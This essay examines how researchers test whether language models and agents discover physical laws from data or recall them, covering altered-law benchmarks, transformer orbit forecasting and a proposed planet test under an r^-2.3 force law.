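Altering a physical law keeps the setting familiar but makes the textbook answer wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) includes a world in which F = mv, so force determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration. An object there stops as soon as nothing pushes it. A model that predicts it will coast has applied real physics where it doesn't hold, and the paper treats such mistakes as direct evidence of how the model reasons. Trajectory predictions can be tested the same way by scoring each one against both the altered law and the real one. An error that matches the real law is much more informative than an equally large error in a random direction.

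Most of the recent experiments with altered laws use agents, models that choose their own experiments and can often run code. *Gravity-Bench-v1* (2025) includes two-body systems in which gravity does not follow the inverse-square law. Given all the observations, o4-mini-high repeatedly estimated the altered exponent correctly. *Gravity-Bench-v1* notes that textbooks rarely discuss this change for two orbiting bodies, so the model is unlikely to have recalled the answer. Every model did considerably worse when it had to choose 100 observations itself. That drop reflects poor planning as well as limited data, so it isn't a learning curve in the usual sense.

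NewtonBench, a set of 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, alters known laws while keeping their units consistent. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the tasks as resistant to memorisation. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, object that the altered laws stay within the same families as the originals. A model could then recall the family and fit it to the altered law.

Wiemann and colleagues built 22 stranger worlds, with features such as hidden particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. Agents launched test particles, observed noisy trajectories, then submitted a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. An attempt passed if the squared prediction error was below 10% of the variance and another language model scored the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1. In five attempts per world, Claude Opus 4.7 passed half of the worlds and GPT-5.5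 passed 36%, although GPT-5.5 had the lower prediction error.

The experiment also produced a kind of learning curve, with rounds of experiments in place of time steps. Claude Opus 4.7's predictions and explanations both improved with more rounds. GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling after four rounds, but its explanations and pass rate did not improve significantly. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tended to settle on a candidate law early and then refine its parameters. A single language model graded the explanations, so small differences in their scores may not mean much. But GPT-5.5's results are close to a direct counterexample to the argument from the learning curve, because its error fell without a better account of the physics.

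Prompts in these experiments often contain hints, which can make a model more likely to discover the law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated rooms, each with one altered law, and told them only to explore. GPT-6-Astra discovered the law in 16.7% of runs, and 11 other models never did. When the prompt warned that laws might be altered and added a clue about the scene, GPT-6-Astra's rate rose to 28.6%.

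Agents in *LLM-IDEA* (2026) received a much stronger hint, in the form of feedback that the exponent of a force need not be a whole number and that a correction of about 1/r^3.4 fitted the data best. An agent that then proposes such a correction has discovered very little. Any report of an altered-law test should therefore include the whole prompt.

Yang and colleagues also included a room with ordinary physics. In that room, the judge rejected 36.1% of reports across all models because they claimed altered laws that did not exist or gave unsupported explanations. One model reported that a grey tile had low friction, although the ball had already been moving before each push. Without such a control, a model that always reports altered laws would seem good at discovering them.

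### Changing the law or leaving the path

Experimenters can also switch the law halfway through a trajectory while keeping the position and velocity continuous. Suppose a planet follows Newton's law for 500 readings and a slightly different law after that. A copier's predictions would be very good before the switch, because the planet keeps retracing the same ellipse. Afterwards they would get worse for several orbits as the planet moved away from the old path. If a model had fitted a force law, its error would jump at once and then shrink as it refitted the constants.

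Slow recovery would not prove that the model was copying, though. An ideal learner that assumed the law never changes would also recover slowly, because 500 old readings would outweigh the first new ones, so the comparison needs a second ideal learner that allows for a switch. Zhang and Gilpin point out that their copying algorithm assumes the statistics of the series stay constant, and that newer forecasting models can already handle simple drift. A model that recovers faster than the copier is somehow discounting old data, but it could be doing so just by attending to recent readings.

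In one of the worlds Wiemann and colleagues built, a force periodically changes sign. Most models failed to explain it, although GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did well. Because the force changes regularly rather than switching once, a formula with a time-dependent term can describe the whole record.

Zhang and Gilpin recommend tests that a model cannot pass by copying, such as inferring parameters that aren't shown in the prompt or predicting behaviour in an unseen bifurcation regime. A bifurcation is a change in the type of behaviour when a parameter crosses some value. For example, the logistic map settles into alternating between 0.513 and 0.799 at r = 3.2, but is chaotic at r = 3.9. A tester could show the model only the alternating series, say that r has increased by 0.7, and ask for the value that follows 0.513.

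A model that copies earlier values would answer 0.799. A model that knew the form of the map could calculate r = 0.799/(0.513 × 0.487), or 3.2, and then predict 3.9 × 0.513 × 0.487, or 0.974. But it could not have found the form in that prompt, which gives only two points on the map, because many curves pass through both. Success would show that the model had retrieved the map and fitted r. A prompt that tests whether a model can find the form has to include more of the map, such as the readings before the series settles.

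Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, tested a related kind of generalisation with reservoir computers, which are networks with fixed random connections where training adjusts only the output layer. One of their test systems was an oscillator that comes to rest at either −3.16 or +3.16, depending on where it starts. They trained a 75-node network on ten trajectories that all ended at −3.16. The network still predicted the other resting point and, for most starting points, which of the two the oscillator would reach.

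The network needed training trajectories that started far from the resting points. When Norton and colleagues restricted the starting positions and velocities to between −4 and 4, the network predicted a false resting point near 1.11. Wide swings probably help because they pass through both sides before the oscillator settles, so the training data come close to many states that lead to the other resting point. On a harder system, a pendulum above three magnets, a larger network predicted the right magnet 67% of the time, compared with 47% for choosing the nearest one.

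These networks learned by training, not from a prompt, and were tested on new starting points under the same parameters, not in a new bifurcation regime. But their results show that a generic learner with no stored physics can sometimes predict states absent from its training data. Success on unseen states therefore rules out plain copying, but doesn't show that a model has retrieved or written down an equation. It is stronger evidence when the test states are further from the data.

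### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can forecast extremely well without having a law that it can use for anything else. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a persistence forecast. They then fine-tuned it to output the force on a planet instead of the planet's next position, using 1% of the forces in our own solar system as examples. Its predictions for the remaining forces were poor.

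After the network was fine-tuned on force strengths from thousands of simulated systems, a program searched for a formula that described its outputs and found a different one for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered the inverse-square law every time when applied to a simple predictor that received the true masses and positions.

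The test with simulated systems is somewhat too hard, because a light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so nobody could work out the absolute force on it from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two forces from every test system in the training data. In the test on our own solar system, they used forces on a relative scale, where the planet's mass doesn't matter. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so neither test measures in-context learning. But the results do show that a network can forecast with very low error without having a force law it can apply to a new task.

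In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the network's design. The original network sorted each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn which bins were neighbours, which it did only roughly. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues fed in continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the earlier positions during training to keep long forecasts stable. They then trained networks with context lengths from 2 to 100 positions.

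The force could be read almost perfectly from the activations of the network given only two positions (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). For the network given 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9. That network instead encoded the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, and its forecasts were more accurate. The paper calls the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them.

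These networks were trained separately, so they do not provide an in-context learning curve, which would require one network with prompts of different lengths. Still, the networks with more context had lower errors but encoded the force less well, the reverse of what we would expect from the argument based on the curve. The star also had the same strength in every training orbit, so the two-position network must have kept the law, including its constant, in its weights. This makes it a clear case of retrieval. The Keplerian network estimated much more from its input.

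Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned Newton's law would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they did not test this or repeat the fine-tuning test that the original network had failed. Both of their networks would probably mispredict a planet's orbit under an altered force law, because one has the wrong law in its weights and the other's predictions rely on the orbit being an ellipse.

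### A planet under a different force law

A test with a planet of this kind can combine several of the controls. The numbers in this proposed test are illustrative calculations, not measurements. A star attracts the planet with a force proportional to r^(−2.3) instead of r^(−2), where r is the distance between them. That distance varies between about 800 and 1,200 units. The prompt lists both of the planet's coordinates 20 times per orbit, rounded to whole units. Ten readings cover half an orbit, 100 cover five orbits, and 1,000 cover fifty.

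The altered law changes the shape of the path. For a nearly circular orbit under a force proportional to r^(−n), the angle between one closest approach and the next is

360° / √(3 − n)

Under Newton's law (n = 2), a planet sweeps through 360° between one closest approach and the next, so it retraces its ellipse. Under the altered law (n = 2.3), it sweeps through about 430°, so the closest point moves round by about 70° each time and the path gradually fills a ring. Because the ring is two-dimensional and the ellipse is a one-dimensional curve, the copying algorithm's scaling exponent drops from about 1 to about ½. A model that only copied would therefore do worse under the altered law, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that it had been relying on Newton's law. Running the copying algorithm on both sets of orbits would show how much worse copying alone does under the altered law.

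In each step, the star's pull moves the planet about 100 units away from where it would have gone in a straight line. The typical one-step errors below follow from that figure, except for the flexible estimator's, which are assumed. The last column shows how far a second body should fall in five steps when the experimenter releases it from rest at a distance of 2,000 units, after the model has seen 1,000 readings of the planet.

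| Process | Error at L = 10 | Error at L = 100 | Error at L = 1,000 | Predicted fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square law, stored strength 20% too high | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Inverse-square law, fitted strength | 5 | 5 | 5 | 330 |
| Power law, fitted strength and exponent | 1 | 1 | under 1 | 260 |
| Flexible estimate of the force from data | 50 | 5 | 1 | unreliable |
| Copying | 600 | 200 | 60 | jumps to the old orbit |
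| Persistence | 310 | 310 | 310 | 0 |

The inverse-square law with a fitted strength predicts the next step surprisingly well. With a suitable strength, it nearly matches the true law between 800 and 1,200 units, and the latest two readings supply the position and velocity. Its error of 5 units would be hard to see on a three-digit scale like the one Liu, Boullé and colleagues used, where each step of the last digit would represent more than 3 units. An ordinary learning curve might therefore fail to distinguish a model that uses the inverse-square law from one that has found the true law.

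Releasing the second body from rest at 2,000 units would clearly separate the true force law from Newton's inverse-square law. The true pull there is 2^(−2.3), or 20%, of its value at 1,000 units, while under the inverse-square law it would be 25%. The body falls about 260 units in five steps, but a model that uses Newton's law would predict about 330. Because the body starts at rest, the model can't get the answer by continuing a curve. Repeating the test at 1,500 and 3,000 units would show whether a single exponent describes all of the model's predictions.

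The most useful graph would plot that implied exponent against L. If the exponent stayed at 2, the model would be relying on Newton's law, even if its one-step error improved. If it started near 2 and moved to 2.3, the model would be using data to correct a remembered law. An efficient learner would get close to 2.3 very early, because ten readings between the closest and farthest points are enough to determine the exponent to within a few hundredths. If no single exponent fitted the predictions at different distances, the model would have at most a local rule for the region the planet had visited.

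Researchers should also compare the copier's and the model's errors on each prediction, because two methods can have the same average error and fail at different moments. There should be two versions of the ideal learner, one that knows the force is a power law and one that assumes only that it varies smoothly with distance. A model that matched the first version at short contexts would almost certainly have used stored knowledge about the form of the law. Plotting each orbit separately would avoid the averaging problem.

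Even with an exponent of 2.3, the model might have recalled from physics books that forces can vary as a power of distance, and fitted only the exponent. A stranger law would make this less likely, such as one whose exponent changes from 2 to 2.6 at a distance of 1,000 units. The planet crosses that distance twice in every cycle, so its path would contain evidence of both exponents. A model that then correctly predicted the fall at 2,000 units would have found a form it is unlikely to have read about.

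### Models that write out reasoning or run code

A reasoning model with a code interpreter could fit the exponent and compute the orbit directly, so its error might drop almost at once, as with the spring. The equation it writes down is much more informative than the curve. A transcript in *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) shows an agent fitting an attractive force with an exponent near 1.5. The agent then checked this against Bertrand's theorem, which says that only inverse-square and spring-like forces make every bounded orbit close, and noted that the simulated orbits did not close. It used remembered physics to support a law it had estimated from data, so its answer belongs in more than one column of the table of controls.

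For such models, the experimenter should freeze the submitted equation and run it on new starting states, so that the model can't adjust it to the test. *Model Discovery Agent* similarly scores forecasts for interventions that the agent has not seen. The form and the constants also need separate scores. On NewtonBench, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) uses another model to judge whether the submitted equation has the right form, ignoring the values of the constants, and separately measures the prediction error on 5,000 inputs. The counterpart of the learning curve would be the smallest L at which the form is right, compared with the L that an ideal learner would need.

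An evaluation also has to establish whether the agent or a separate program estimated the constants. In the experiments of Wiemann and colleagues, the agent chose the form of the final law, and a standard fitting program adjusted up to five constants in it. A formula with five constants may fit a narrow range of data well without resembling the true law, which is another reason to test it far from the data. Code can also reveal copying, since a program that searches the record for the nearest earlier state is easy to recognise.

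A correct equation may still be a guess. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law in 16.7% of runs, but the judge found that none of its reports had adequate experimental support. GPT-6-Astra's reports almost always had support, but it identified the law completely in only 19% of them. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) also finds that agents do not consistently choose the best law among the candidates they have generated. Experimenters should therefore keep the rejected candidates as well as the final answer. If an agent proposes the right law early and then discards it, the problem is how it weighs evidence, not its ability to come up with the law.
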